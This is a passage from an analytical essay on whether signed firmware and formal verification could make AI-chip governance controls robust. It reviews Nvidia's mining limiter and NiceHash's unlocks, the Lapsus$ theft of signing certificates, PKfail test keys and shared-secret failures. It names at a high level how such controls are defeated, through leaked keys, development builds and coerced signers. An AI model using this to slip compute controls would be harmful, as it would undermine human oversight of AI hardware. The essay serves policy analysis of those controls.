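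In May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that Nvidia would limit other models too. The change applied only to newly made cards, which Nvidia's partners labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) describes the updated limiter in these cards and later RTX 3060s, and gives the dates of NiceHash's two workarounds. In May 2022, the full unlock did not cover the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a newer limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* covers their partial unlock.

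It is harder to say whether verification would have stopped NiceHash, because that depends on how the workarounds operated. A proof might have helped if the software exploited a bug, but if it disguised its mining so that it no longer matched the pattern, the limiter may have been working exactly as specified.

Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. On the cards that Nvidia began limiting in May 2021, the limiter worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine, and on most models it did nothing for the last four months before that change. This may have been worthwhile for a company trying to make its cards less attractive to miners for a while, but it falls far short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart suggested for treaties.

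### The 2022 theft

In February 2022 a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia said it discovered the incident on 23 February (IT Pro, *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*). On 1 March it confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive (2022) that the attacker had stolen employee credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking it online.

Deepwatch's *NVIDIA Confirms Data Was Stolen as Lapsus$ Takes Credit* (2022) reports that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, and that it released about 20 gigabytes. Nvidia doesn't seem to have confirmed the terabyte figure. Venafi, which sells certificate management tools, quotes the group's demand that Nvidia "push an update" removing the mining limiter from all its 30-series cards. Lapsus$ threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if Nvidia didn't comply.

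The released files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys, and criminals were soon signing malware with them, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2022) described the certificates as "reported to be leaked" and said they had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate, but IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows is more lenient with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, and the newer Nvidia certificate was issued on 27 July 2015.

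Those certificates are used to sign Windows software, and nobody seems to have reported the theft of the keys that sign Nvidia's GPU firmware. The group's demand suggests it didn't have those keys, since with them it could probably have removed the limiter itself. No public evidence shows that the stolen files helped NiceHash, although its full workaround came about ten weeks after the theft.

Verifying the GPU's firmware would not have protected files on Nvidia's office network. A verified signature check in Windows would still have accepted the malware if the check's specification included the exception for old certificates.

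### PKfail and the test keys

Most PCs also have secure boot, which relies on a master key called the Platform Key. The holder of its private half can change the lists of software that the computer may start. Each manufacturer is supposed to generate its own key, but many build their firmware on code from a supplier such as American Megatrends (AMI), which comes with a test key. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported that hundreds of products had gone on sale with the test key still in place, some with certificates marked "DO NOT TRUST". It called the problem PKfail.

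Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found untrusted keys in more than 10%. The oldest affected image dated from 2012. There were 22 different keys, and unrelated manufacturers shared some of them. The private half of one key was in source code that somebody, probably a contractor's employee, had published on GitHub, in a file with a four-character password.

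Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, counted the firmware images that the public had sent to Binarly's free scanner. Of 10,095 images, 791 (7.8%) contained an untrusted key. (Pagani gives 8.5%, which is the ratio of affected images to safe ones.) The affected images came from cash machines, medical devices and voting machines. The most common key, found in 230 images, was the one from GitHub.

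These computers' boot code could have been perfect. The natural theorem for secure boot leaves the key open:

$$\text{for every key } K \text{ and image } m:\quad \text{Executes}_K(m) \Rightarrow \text{a holder of } K\text{'s private half authorised } m$$

This is just as true when *K* is a test key whose private half is on the internet. A simple check at the factory would have helped more than the proof. According to CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, no automatic safeguard kept keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" out of finished products. AMI told CERT/CC that it supplies test keys only for development. Phoenix, another supplier, said that every independent firmware company has at some time had a customer who failed to replace the test keys.

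Publicity seems to have fixed most of this. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device released that year (*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, 2025). Leaked keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks firmware at an earlier stage, are harder to replace because a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key is fused into the hardware. Some devices therefore still depended on leaked keys two years after thieves took four of them from the computer maker MSI.

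### Secrets that all chips share

CSS and HDCP failed because one discovery worked on every device. Giving each AI chip its own random signing key avoids the simplest form of this failure. The regulator's public key can be the same on every chip because it isn't secret.

But giving each chip its own key is not enough if somebody can compute all the keys from one secret, as with HDCP. A factory that derived every device key from a master seed would recreate this problem. A single database of device secrets would also recreate it, because a thief who copied the database could write licences for every chip listed. A regulator would need such a database for Petrie's off-switch without cryptography.

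A chip maker also usually uses one firmware-signing key for a whole product line. It could instead give each batch of chips its own key. Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only 6 in Acer's. They point out that with more keys, each theft affects fewer devices, but the manufacturer has more keys to track and protect. Separate keys also don't help against a flaw in a boot ROM that all the chips share, like the one in the Nintendo Switch.

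### Mistakes and pressure at the signer

In two of these cases, manufacturers undid their own protection by letting something from development into production. Nvidia's retail cards accepted a development driver, and the PCs affected by PKfail trusted a development key. Microsoft made a related mistake when it signed a start-up program that contained a memory error. Matrosov and Pagani report that attackers could use the program to bypass secure boot on any computer that trusted the key Microsoft uses to sign other companies' software.

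Requiring several parties to sign each update, as in the flexHEG proposal, makes it harder for one company to lift the restriction by accident. It would also have made the Lapsus$ demand harder to meet, because Nvidia couldn't have agreed to it alone. A government could put far more pressure on a chip maker than Lapsus$ did, and several signers in different countries would be harder to coerce than one.

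Extra signatures add little protection, however, if every signer approves whatever file the manufacturer sends. Formal verification could help here. If the signers refuse any version without a machine-checked proof that the licence check is active, they will reject a development build with the check removed. They would also reject a build with a memory error like the one in the program Microsoft signed. They would still need to check that the file contains the right keys.

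### How AI chips differ from consumer goods

A supporter of chip governance could fairly reply that these are all consumer products. Film studios could not inspect customers' homes, and Nvidia had no practical way to find out who was mining with driver 470.05. A regulator could register every AI chip, require regular signed reports from each and send inspectors to the few companies that own most of them. If one chip's key leaked, the regulator could reject that chip's reports, much as AACS was designed to recover from leaked keys.

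Large buyers also have more to lose than miners did. A cloud company that unlocked its chips would risk losing access to the next generation, whereas a miner who installed a leaked driver risked almost nothing. This is a good argument about companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but it applies much less to a smuggler who never expected to buy openly again, or to a state that already has the chips it needs and keeps inspectors out.

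Having few buyers also has a disadvantage, because a break can go unnoticed. DeCSS had to spread to millions of people before it mattered much to the film industry, which made it impossible to miss. A single owner with 50,000 chips could use a leaked signing key on all of them without telling anyone.
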